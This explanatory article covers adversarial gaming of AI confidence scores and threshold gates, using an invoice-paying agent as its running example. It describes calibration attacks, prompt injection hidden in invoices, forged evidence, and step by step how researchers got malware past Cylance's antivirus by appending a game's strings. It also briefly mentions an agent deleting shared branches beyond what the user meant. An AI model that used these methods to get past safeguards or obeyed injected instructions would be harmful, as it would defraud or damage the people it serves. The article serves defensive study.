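# Adversarial gaming of AI confidence scores, and layered defences through logging, verification and human confirmation

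## Confidence scores, threshold gates and layers of defence

A confidence score is a number that an automated system attaches to an output to indicate how likely the output is to be right or safe. Many systems use this score to decide when to act without human approval. For example, a company might have an AI agent pay its invoices. (An agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions through software tools as well as writing text.) The agent reads each invoice, works out whom to pay and how much, and produces a score. If the score is at least 95%, the agent pays the invoice. Otherwise, the invoice goes to a clerk in accounts. This is a threshold gate, a rule that lets an action run when a score reaches a set value and otherwise stops it or asks a person.

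Suppose someone sends the company a doctored invoice. It has a real supplier's logo and layout and an amount in the usual range, but the bank account on it belongs to the sender. The agent's confidence score is 99%, so the invoice passes the gate and the payment goes out before any person looks at it.

Threshold gates are common. Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026) recommends that software handle routine invoice coding (assigning each invoice to the right place in the books) and that a human review anything past a risk or uncertainty threshold. IBM describes invoice software that sends low-confidence fields to people and also compares the invoice with the company's own records. A decent score lets clerks spend their limited time on the invoices most likely to be wrong. But the gate is only as good as the score it uses, and that score can come from several different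 sources.

### Where the number comes from

The oldest case is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of labels. It computes a raw score for each label, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score of label $k$ and $K$ is the number of labels. The label with the largest $p_k$ is the prediction, and its $p_k$ is the confidence score.

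Suppose a classifier sorts incoming documents into "genuine invoice", "duplicate" and "suspicious", and gives one document the raw scores 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3. Dividing each by the sum gives rounded probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The classifier therefore labels the document genuine with 94% confidence, and a gate set at 95% holds it back. If the first raw score rises from 4 to 5 and the others stay the same, the confidence rises to 98% and the document passes the gate, even though its label has not changed.

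This number estimates the probability that the label is right, *given that one of the three labels is right*. The condition matters because the outputs have to add up to 1 whatever the input is. Even a holiday photograph would get scores for "genuine", "duplicate" and "suspicious", and one of them could be much higher than the others.

A language model has no fixed list of labels. It writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each token has a probability given everything before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, combine these into one score with the geometric mean, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long:

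$$c = \left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1}, q)\right]^{1/n}$$

where $q$ is the text that precedes the answer. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 have a product of 0.684, and the cube root of that is 0.88. This is the probability of a piece of text following another piece of text. It reflects what sounds plausible in the light of the training data, as *Certainty robustness* (2026) points out, and not verified fact. It also moves with the preceding text. Kim and Kang scored the same answers once after a bare question and once after the prompt that had produced them, and the average score went from 0.149 to 0.732.

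Another method is to run the model several times on the same question and count how often the answers agree. If nine out of ten readings of an invoice give the same account number, the score is 0.9. This score estimates only the chance that another run would give the same answer. Its users hope that a model that can answer correctly will do so consistently. But a model can also repeat the same mistake on every run, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistency does not guarantee correctness.

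Another way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Verbal confidence is the confidence a language model states in its own words or numbers, typically when a prompt asks for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. A gate needs that probability, but the model's stated confidence is generated text, and only training can tie it to how often the model is right. In a hybrid method, which *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) lists as P(True), the model rates its own answer as 0 or 1, and the probability of the token "1" is the score.

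Finally, a separate model can give the proposed action a risk score. This is the probability that the action belongs to the category the model's builders labelled as harmful, so it depends on their definition of harm. The advantage is that the score comes from a different system than the one that proposed the action.

Vendors define their confidence scores differently. According to Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, a value of 0.95 from its document reader indicates a prediction that is likely correct 19 times out of 20. LandingAI, which sells a similar product, warns customers that its score, also between 0 and 1, is not a probability of correctness and is useful only for ranking. A company that switches from one product to the other and leaves its gate at 0.95 has changed its payment policy, probably without noticing. Microsoft also supplies several scores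 for one document, covering confidence in the transcription of a word, confidence in the position of a field's value, and how closely the document resembles the training examples. A cleanly printed forgery on a familiar template could score high on all of them.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should turn out right. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

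$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The usual measure of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

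Here are ten made-up predictions in bins of width 0.2. The lower bins are empty.

| Bin | Confidence of each prediction | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.99, 0.97, 0.96 (wrong), 0.94, 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.76, 0.72, 0.70 (wrong), 0.68, 0.64 (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.13. The system is overconfident in both bins. (Ten predictions are far too few for a real estimate.)

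An average calibration error can hide poor calibration in the range a gate uses. A gate at 95% uses only the top of the range, and three predictions in the table clear it, one of which is wrong. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.16 here.

A well-calibrated score can still be useless to a gate. The system in the table is right seven times out of ten. If it had given every prediction a score of 0.70, its ECE would have been zero, but a gate couldn't have used the score to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure this separation with the AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. The AUROC is 0.71 for the system in the table and would be 0.5, the same as chance, if every score were identical.

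The definition also depends on a population of inputs. "Right 80% of the time" means right on 80% of some stream of inputs, normally one similar to the stream used to test the system. An invoice that a fraudster has tuned to score well is not a random draw from that stream.

### Moving the threshold

A gate can fail in two ways. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a safeguard lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Statisticians call these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes how the company screens its coding agent's actions, uses the same terms.

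For a fixed score, moving the threshold buys less of one at the price of more of the other. Suppose the invoice agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 harmless:

| Threshold | Dangerous payments that run | Miss rate | Harmless payments stopped | False-alarm rate | Cases for the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 40% | 20 | 2% | 32 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 20% | 98 | 10% | 114 |
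| 0.99 | 1 | 5% | 392 | 40% | 411 |

The figures are invented, but the trade-off they show is real. Only a score that separates the two groups more cleanly improves both columns at once. The miss rate is also different from the share of executed payments that are dangerous, which looks much better. At a threshold of 0.95, 886 payments run and only 4 of them are dangerous, which is under half a per cent, but those 4 are a fifth of all the dangerous payments the gate checked.

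The right threshold depends on how much a mistake costs compared with asking. If asking the clerk costs €5 and a wrong payment costs €100, acting alone at confidence $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times 100$ euros, which is less than €5 when $p$ is above 0.95. A 95% gate therefore makes sense when a mistake costs about twenty times as much as a question, assuming that the score is calibrated and the clerk catches the errors. If a wrong payment would lose €10,000, the threshold rises to 0.9995. Few people can check calibration at that level, because even a perfectly calibrated system would make only about five errors in 10,000 such predictions. This is one reason to govern high-stakes actions (those that are hard to reverse or do serious harm if wrong) by a rule about the action itself, whatever the score.

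### Three questions behind one number

The discussion so far has used "right", "safe" and "not dangerous" interchangeably, which relying on a single score encourages. There are three separate questions: whether the answer is correct, whether it is what the user asked for, and whether the action is harmful.

If the agent's 99% score on the doctored invoice is the probability that it has read the account number correctly, the score may be entirely accurate, because the agent did read the number correctly. But the account doesn't belong to the supplier the company wanted to pay, and money transferred to a thief is hard to recover. The score doesn't measure whether the account is the right one or whether a mistaken payment could be reversed.

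An agent can also be right about the facts and still go beyond what the user meant. Anthropic describes a user who asked its coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete the ones that matched a pattern. Even if all of those branches were old, the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. A user can also explicitly ask for something harmful, such as deleting the only copy of a ledger, and an agent can carry out the request without error.

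Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes a related distinction in its security guidance for agents, under the heading *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*. An agent's confidence in its own output is useful when a reviewer has to judge whether a recommendation is correct. It is much less useful when the reviewer has to judge whether a risky action should go ahead, because an agent mostly proposes actions to which it already gives high scores. For those decisions, AWS recommends signals from systems independent of the agent, such as policy checks and detectors of unusual behaviour. However, a check that is independent of the agent can still fail if it relies on forged source material. AWS also offers a "grounding" score, which measures whether the source material supports the agent's response, and a forged invoice would support a payment to the account listed on it.

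The second question is often harder than it looks because users leave so much unspecified. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts the tasks in two sets of security tests for agents by how much the user has specified. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a named file. The user has authorised a payment, but whoever wrote the file chose the payee and the amount. In another, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notices and follow the instructions in them, so the author of the file also chooses what action the agent takes.

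### Doctored inputs and the layers around the gate

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or altered to make a system err. In its glossary, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an "adversarial example" slightly more narrowly, as a modified sample that makes a deployed machine-learning model misclassify or misbehave.

The forged account number is the crudest version, and it might fool a clerk as well. A calibration attack is more specific. It uses an adversarial input to change the model's confidence without changing the predicted label. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) treats this as an optimisation problem. To produce overconfidence, the attacker looks for a small change to the input that makes $1 - p_k$ as small as possible while $k$ stays the predicted label. The step from 0.94 to 0.98 in the softmax example is a change of this kind. The attack can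 also produce underconfidence, which in the case of the invoice agent would push genuine invoices below the gate and leave the clerk with too many to review.

Prompt injection targets an AI agent's task instead of its confidence score. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. NIST distinguishes a direct form, in which the attacker is the person typing, from an indirect form, in which the attacker controls a resource that the system reads, such as an invoice. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reproduces a test in which the user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the bill contains an instruction to send a small sum to another account first. The agent receives the user's request and the injected instruction in one stream of text and has to work out which has authority.

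Designers therefore put other safeguards around the gate. An action checker, a separate program or model between the agent and the bank, automatically judges a proposed action before it runs. Human confirmation requires a person to approve a particular action before it runs, but reviewers can become less attentive as requests accumulate, a problem called approval fatigue. An audit log, kept outside the acting system's control, records what was read, proposed, approved and done. It cannot stop the payment, but it can let people find out what happened and who else received the same invoice.

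Defence in depth means arranging several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. The layers protect less than their separate miss rates suggest if one cause can make several of them fail, which is called a shared failure. For example, if the action checker and the clerk both judge the payment from the invoice, one forged account number can get past both.

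## Theory: why a score cannot vouch for an input chosen by an adversary

The sender of the doctored invoice wanted an input that would score well. Four arguments suggest that such an input is usually available, and that a high score on it is weak evidence that the payment is safe. They concern the arithmetic behind scores, the meaning of calibration, forged evidence, and how an agent picks its own proposals. Each argument has a serious reply, and some of the replies include theorems.

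### Many small changes add up

Suppose a simple fraud model looks at 100 features of an invoice, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. The total is a raw score $s$, also called a logit, and the logistic function turns it into a probability that the invoice is genuine:

$$s = b + \sum_{i=1}^{100} w_i x_i, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Suppose every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. A forged invoice gets $s = -2$, a probability of 12%, and a gate set at 95% stops it. The forger then moves each feature by 0.7, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each move adds only 0.07 to $s$, but together they add 7, which raises $s$ to 5 and the probability to 99.3%, so the invoice passes.

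The direction of the changes matters much more than their size. If the forger had moved every feature by 0.7 in a random direction, most of the moves would have cancelled out, and the typical shift would have been about 0.7 instead of 7. Even if a shift of that size had favoured the forger, it would have raised the probability only from 12% to 21%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this the standard explanation of adversarial inputs. If a model has $n$ input features with an average weight of size $m$, and each feature can change by at most $\epsilon$, the largest possible shift is $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of features even when the limit on each change stays the same. With 10,000 features instead of 100, the forger in the example would need to move each one by only 0.007.

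A deep network has no single weight for each input, but its gradient plays a similar role because it measures how a tiny change to each input affects the network's error. Goodfellow and colleagues' "fast gradient sign method" moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. This is exactly the worst possible change for the logistic model and only an approximation for a deep network, but the approximation is good enough to fool trained networks in the laboratory. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to engineers building networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

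The linear explanation may be wrong for deep networks. Many of them use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many regions, so if the explanation were right, a picture and its altered version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network's output bends more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This is evidence against the linear explanation for deep networks, but the attack works just as well either way, and the logistic calculation still holds.

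Goodfellow and colleagues themselves offer a better reply. A shallow linear model can't avoid this weakness, but a deep network can at least represent a function that stays flat around every training example, though training may not find one. When they trained a network on altered images of handwritten digits, its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence was still 81.4% on the ones it got wrong. The training greatly reduced successful attacks, but a low score didn't reliably flag the rest.

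### Certificates for small changes

A stronger defence is to prove a limit on the damage. Such a proof, called a certificate, guarantees that for every change to an input up to some size $R$, the predicted label stays the same and the confidence stays between a lower and an upper bound. Size is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One way to get a certificate is to run the classifier on many noisy copies of the input and combine the results, because the combined result can't change abruptly as the input changes.

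*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) extends this from single predictions to the calibration of a whole set. The easier case is the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the worst case, every right answer has its lower confidence bound and every wrong answer has its upper bound. For example, a right answer might have confidence 0.90 with bounds of 0.80 and 0.95, and a wrong answer confidence 0.60 with bounds of 0.50 and 0.75. The Brier score is then (0.01 + 0.36)/2 = 0.19, and the attacker can't push it above (0.04 + 0.56)/2 = 0.30.

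The expected calibration error is harder to bound because changing a prediction's confidence can also move the prediction to a different bin. Emde and colleagues search for the worst case numerically, so their bound is approximate and the true worst case could be higher. These are their results for conventionally hardened models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The second column expresses each radius as an equal change to every colour value in the picture, on a scale of 0 to 255.

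| Radius $R$ | Equal change to each value | Predictions certified right | Worst calibration error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 83–86% | 11% |
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 74–78% | 28% |
| 0.50 | 2.3 | 56–59% | 49% |
| 1.00 | 4.6 | 35–38% | 56% |

At a radius of 1, the attacker can change each value by less than 2% of its range, yet confidence and accuracy could already differ by an average of 56 percentage points. Training the models against attacks on calibration reduces this gap to 47 points, which is still too large to justify relying on a 95% gate.

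In October 2026 a successor appeared that works on an existing network without retraining it. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, bound the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for each bin, which is closer to what a gate needs than an overall average:

$$\text{gap under attack} \;\le\; \text{measured gap} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}} + L R$$

The middle term allows for sampling error, where $m$ is the number of examples in the bin and $\alpha$, the accepted chance of error, is 5%. In the last term, $L$ is the steepest slope of the confidence at any of those examples. With a measured gap of 0.03, 200 examples, a slope of 0.5 and a radius of 0.1, the bound is 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.18. More than half of the bound comes from having only 200 examples.

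Fillioux and colleagues tested the bound on 11 medical image tasks at a radius of 0.1. It held in 90% to 99% of bins on data similar to the calibration data, compared with under half for two simpler methods. It held less often on data that differed from the calibration data, and in only 23% of bins for one older type of network under some attacks. They measure the slope at the original image, so a network that is flat there and steep a short distance away can break the bound. They call the work an exploratory first step, which seems right.

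The more basic limitation is that a certificate covers only changes within the radius $R$. A fraudster who replaces the account number or adds a paragraph to a letter isn't trying to keep the change small, and the accounts department can't force them to.

### High confidence far from the training data

If attackers can make large changes to an input, they can move it far from anything a ReLU network has seen and still get a high confidence score. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Under a very mild condition on the network, when almost any input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%.

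The proof rests on the linear regions mentioned above. There are finitely many of them, and each is convex, meaning that a straight line can't leave a region and later come back into it. A line running outward from the origin therefore crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in one last region for good. In that region, the raw score of each class $j$ is a straight-line function of $\alpha$, with slope $\langle v_j, x\rangle$ and a constant $a_j$. If class $k$ has the steepest slope, its lead over every other class grows without limit, and the softmax turns the lead into certainty:

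$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{-\alpha \langle v_k - v_j,\, x\rangle - (a_k - a_j)}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1$$

With two classes, equal constants and slopes that differ by 0.2, the confidence is 88% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 50$. The mild condition is that no two classes have identical weights in that last region, since otherwise their scores could stay equal however large $\alpha$ becomes.

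A common fix for overconfidence, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax. Here it only raises the $\alpha$ needed to reach a given confidence. If the constant is 2, the network reaches 99.995% at $\alpha = 100$ instead of 50. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the network assigns these inputs high confidence.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Even so, when Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise and clipped it to the valid range for images, ordinary networks were more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

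The best reply is that overconfidence on strange inputs comes from this architecture rather than from classification in general. Hein and colleagues prove a theorem for radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of terms that fade with distance from the training examples. Far from all of those examples, every raw score is close to zero and each of $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$, so a gate could abstain on unfamiliar inputs. They left open whether a modern neural network could have the same provable property. Instead, they tried to train networks to behave this way by penalising confidence on noise images and on the variations of them that raise confidence most.

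For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average confidence on noise from 83% to 10%, the minimum possible with ten classes. On noise that an attacker had optimised, it fell from 100% to 11%. But on photographs from a related collection with different classes, it stayed at 76%. On adversarial versions of the network's own test pictures, it fell from 100% to 63%, which is somewhat surprising because the training had used only noise.

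Abstention works well on inputs that look nothing like the training data, but a competent forger has little reason to send one. A forger would instead use a real supplier's template, because the resulting invoice closely resembles the training data.

### Calibration is an average

Suppose now that nothing is wrong with the network and its score is well calibrated. Over some months, 8,000 invoices pass a gate at 99%, and 80 of them turn out to be wrong. That is 1%, exactly as promised. A fraudster then sends 100 crafted invoices that all pass. The gate has now let through 8,100 invoices, of which 180 are wrong:

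$$\frac{80 + 100}{8{,}000 + 100} = 2.2\%$$

The error rate is 100% for the crafted invoices, but the overall error rate has risen only from 1% to 2.2%. Both figures can be true because calibration describes a group of predictions and doesn't identify which ones are wrong.

Someone who knew the outcome of every payment would notice the rise from 80 errors to 180, because chance alone would move the count by only about 9 in either direction. But a company usually learns about a diverted payment when the real supplier complains, which can take weeks. If it audits 200 of the passed invoices in the meantime, the expected number of errors rises from 2 to 4.4. Even with no fraud, an audit of that size would find four or more errors about one time in seven.

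Measuring calibration as a whole takes far more data. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) presents an estimator with a guarantee, which its authors believe to be the best available for their setting. It needs about ten million samples to estimate the calibration error to within about 0.02. The crafted invoices changed the error rate by 0.012, which is smaller than that margin.

It is worth checking calibration separately for new suppliers, large amounts or changed bank details, as well as on average. But these checks protect only the groups that somebody thought of, and an attacker can choose a different group afterwards.

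### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction looks like a remedy because its guarantee assumes almost nothing about the model. It replaces a single answer and its confidence with a set of answers that contains the right one at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. For invoices, the method could take 99 past examples with known answers and compute how poorly the model rated each correct answer, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave that answer. The 90th smallest of these numbers becomes the cut-off. For a new invoice, the method computes the same number for each candidate answer and keeps every answer at or below the cut-off.

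The guarantee depends on the new invoice being *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that all orderings of the 100 invoices are equally likely. Its number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of falling among the lowest 90. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) states the general theorem and notes that it bounds only the average error. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies the method to panels of language models that debate a question, lists both conditions among its limitations.

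An invoice that a fraudster has chosen for its score is not exchangeable with the others. Its rank depends on what the fraudster could arrange, so the proof no longer applies.

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured how much this matters for language models. They calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model had answered alone, aiming for 90% coverage (the share of answer sets that contain the right answer). When they showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 74%.

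In another test, Hu and Su let the attacker target only the 10% of questions on which the four models combined were least confident, which requires no knowledge of the right answers. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, so the average again hid most of the damage. They also rebuilt a published gate that acts when the set contains a single answer and refers the question to a person when it contains more. Among the questions where the false conversation turned a right answer into a wrong one, the gate acted on the attacker's answer without human input 12% of the time. For the largest single model they tested, which had been the most confident of all before it was misled, this happened 71% of the time.

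One way to repair the guarantee is to borrow the radius $R$ from the certificates. For each candidate answer, the system uses the most favourable score that any change up to $R$ could have produced, which makes the sets larger. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) explains why this works. If the ordinary set for the untouched input contained the right answer, the enlarged set for the altered input contains it as well, so coverage can't fall below its target. Another approach, which *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) analyses, is to attack the calibration data before setting the cut-off. The enlarged sets send more questions to people, and their guarantee covers only changes up to $R$. The proofs also need checking, since Massena and colleagues found a subtle mistake in an earlier published guarantee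 about coverage under attack, which a later paper had repeated.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) gives a coverage guarantee that does not assume exchangeability. For each input, its system either outputs a set of possible answers or asks for the correct one. The system chooses at random when to ask and adjusts its cut-off, which keeps its expected coverage close to a chosen target on *any* sequence of inputs, including one that an adversary designed. The share of inputs it asks about falls in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$ for $T$ inputs. If the constant of proportionality is 1, it asks about one in twenty of 8,000 invoices, or 400.

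This guarantee is of limited use to the accounts department because it requires the adversary to fix the whole sequence in advance, whereas a real fraudster can watch which invoices get paid and adapt. It is also only a long-run average. Coverage of 99% over 8,000 invoices allows 80 misses, and all 80 could be crafted invoices.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) derives the corresponding results for gates on an agent's actions. Calibrating a gate on $n$ known dangerous examples cannot certify a miss rate below $1/(n+1)$ unless the gate blocks everything. If an agent takes 20 steps per task and should complete an unsafe task at most 5% of the time, Ray's simplest method requires a miss rate of at most 0.25% per step. Certifying that rate requires at least 399 confirmed dangerous examples, which few companies have.

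Ray then lets an adversary alter what the gate sees after the calibration is finished. If the alteration can raise the miss rate of a single step by at most $\eta$, the bound for a task of $H$ steps goes from $\delta$ to

$$\delta + H\eta$$

With $\delta = 5\%$, $H = 20$ and $\eta = 3\%$, the certified 5% becomes 65%. A designer can allow for the attack by calibrating to a stricter target, but only if someone has verified that $\eta$ is below 0.25%.

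Even without an attacker, the steps of an agent's task are not exchangeable, because each action changes what the agent sees next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that applying the method separately at each step therefore provides no guarantee for the whole task.

### Forged evidence

The invoice agent might also reason perfectly from a false document. Suppose that 1% of suppliers change banks in a given year, and that 90% of those send a letter about it. Among the suppliers that haven't changed banks, a letter turns up in only 0.09% of cases, through clerical mix-ups and the like. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a supplier really has changed banks, given a letter, is

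$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.0009} = 91\%$$

Now fraudsters start sending letters in the name of 2% of the suppliers that haven't changed banks. Replacing 0.0009 with 0.02 lowers the result to 31%. A pool of 10,000 suppliers still produces 90 genuine letters, but the number of false ones rises from about 9 to 198.

An agent that learned from last year's letters will go on reporting 91%. The attacker has changed how often false letters arrive, and a letter's value as evidence depends on that frequency. No one has tampered with the model, and its calculation is correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a similar case in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen: once the agent has misread something, a well-calibrated estimator may assign high confidence to conclusions drawn from the incorrect input.

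If the company knows about the fraud, the agent should update its score to 31%, and a gate at 95% will then stop every letter. But this also holds up 90 honest suppliers, and someone has to know the current fraud rate, which the fraudsters can change at any time.

A better response is to collect evidence that the attacker doesn't control. Suppose a clerk phones the supplier on the number already on file, and the person who answers confirms the change in 98% of genuine cases and 1% of fraudulent ones. A confirmation then raises the probability that the change is genuine from 31% to 98%. If the clerk dials the number printed on the letter, a fraudster would answer and confirm every time, so the probability stays at about 31%.

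The same applies to second opinions from other models. In Hu and Su's experiment, averaging the four models gave little protection because all four were given the same invented conversation and erred in the same direction.

### Selection

The last argument applies even if no one has forged anything. An agent proposes only the actions it already rates highly. Suppose it considers 1,000 actions, 900 harmless and 100 dangerous, and gives a high score to 90% of the harmless ones and 10% of the dangerous ones. The score is informative, so when the agent proposes only the high-scoring actions, 810 harmless and 10 dangerous, the dangerous share falls from 10% to 1.2%.

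The agent's score has already been used to filter the proposals, so a gate that checks again whether it is high gives the same result for all 820 and can't separate the 10 remaining dangerous actions from the rest.

This is why AWS distinguishes between the evaluator pattern, in which a reviewer judges whether a recommendation is correct, and the gate pattern, in which a reviewer decides whether a high-risk action may run. AWS calls the agent's own confidence less useful in the gate pattern. Besides independent checks, it suggests showing the reviewer any warning that the request looks manipulated, and similar past decisions so that anything unusual stands out. Some action checkers ignore the agent's own account of what it is doing for the same reason.

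This argument is weaker than it may appear, because agents don't always hold back doubtful ideas, especially when a user has told them to produce something. A proposal scored 0.91 may be riskier than one scored 0.999. AWS's wording, "less useful", is consistent with this. The agent's score is still worth recording, and a low one is a good reason to stop.

How much a score can help a gate depends on the information used to produce it. Ray proves that for a single decision based on fixed information, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-alarm rate, which no rule, ensemble or wrapper using the same information can beat. In the bank example, if a forged letter looks exactly like a genuine one, a gate that checks only the letter must treat both alike. If it lets through 30% of the letters, it misses 30% of the frauds and stops 70% of the honest suppliers, however sophisticated the model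 reading them. Additional information can improve the trade-off, as the phone call did, though Ray adds that it doesn't always.

Attackers also select their inputs. An attacker who can retry needs only one success, and may keep whichever version of an invoice gets through. Ray gives the chance that at least one of $H$ independent attempts gets past a gate with miss rate $\beta$ as $1-(1-\beta)^H$. If a gate stops 95% of dangerous actions, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets past it is 64%.

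## Reports of scores gamed in deployed products

The forger in the earlier example knew every weight in the fraud model. People who attack real products start out knowing less, but they can sometimes learn a great deal, as security researchers did with an antivirus program and an email filter in 2019. In 2026, researchers and criminals got harmful files past the automatic scanners of a marketplace for AI-agent add-ons.

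### An antivirus score that rewarded added text

CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product whose neural network scored each program file from −1000 (malicious) to +1000 (benign). In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (July 2019), the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber described its own method for getting around the product.

The researchers first turned on the product's detailed log, which recorded a score of −852 for a slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing Windows passwords. They then found the scoring function inside the installed product and wrote a small program that called it directly, which let them score as many files as they liked on their own computer.

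The network used about 7,000 features of a file. Some, such as the number of sections, are hard to change without breaking the program. But many depended only on which strings the file contained (runs of readable text, such as menu labels or error messages). The product looked up each string in a large built-in list, and every match raised or lowered some features.

The list was scrambled, so the researchers had to guess which strings counted as harmless. A separate part of the product could overrule the network for a few dozen families of programs, one of them named after a popular online game. The researchers bought the game, copied the text from its main program file and added it to the end of Mimikatz. The score went from −852 to +999, and the altered malware they tried still ran on Cylance-protected machines.

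The same treatment worked on all of the top ten malware samples of May 2019. For a larger set of 384 malicious files, Skylight Cyber reports a success rate of "close to 90%" in its summary and 88.54% (340 files) in its detailed results. The 88.54% rate comes from adding the text several times. CPO Magazine printed 83% for the same set, which may be the rate from adding the text once.

*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a vulnerability note from the CERT Coordination Center, gives the reported rate as about 85% and the rate in Cylance's internal tests as 50%. It adds that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

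Cylance objected to the term "universal bypass". According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware*, the company said the technique got past one of its anti-malware components in certain circumstances. That may be true of some configurations, but no other component stopped the altered files in Skylight Cyber's tests.

A model probably gives so much weight to text that anyone can paste in because that text was good evidence in the files it was trained on. Malware authors had little reason to include a game's menu labels, so a file with those labels was almost certainly the game. Suppose a string appears in 1% of harmless files and 0.01% of malicious ones. Finding it multiplies the odds that a file is harmless by 100. If the odds start at 10,000 to 1 against and the model treats strings as independent, three such strings bring them to 100 to 1 in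 favour, or a 99% probability. As with the forged bank letters, the strings lose their value as evidence once attackers start using them, but the model still multiplies the odds by 100 for each one.

Skylight Cyber also suspected, but could not confirm, that Cylance had retrained its network after making an exception for the game, which would have strengthened the bias.

Cylance made three fixes. It added controls to the part of the product that reads files, so as to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. It changed the model to detect when certain features carry disproportionate weight. And it removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. (A more radical fix would be to let added text count only against a file and never for it. That would defeat this trick, but probably at the price of more false alarms on programs such as the game.)

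CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published strings from working and to make similar tricks harder to find. But it did not expect an easy solution, because it saw the flaw as one case of a general weakness in machine learning and thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for attacks. It inferred this from successful attacks on image and face recognition, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder. Seven weeks after its first report, Skylight Cyber wrote that the method still worked on the home edition. It could not check Cylance's statement that the enterprise edition was safe.

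### An email filter that sent out its scores

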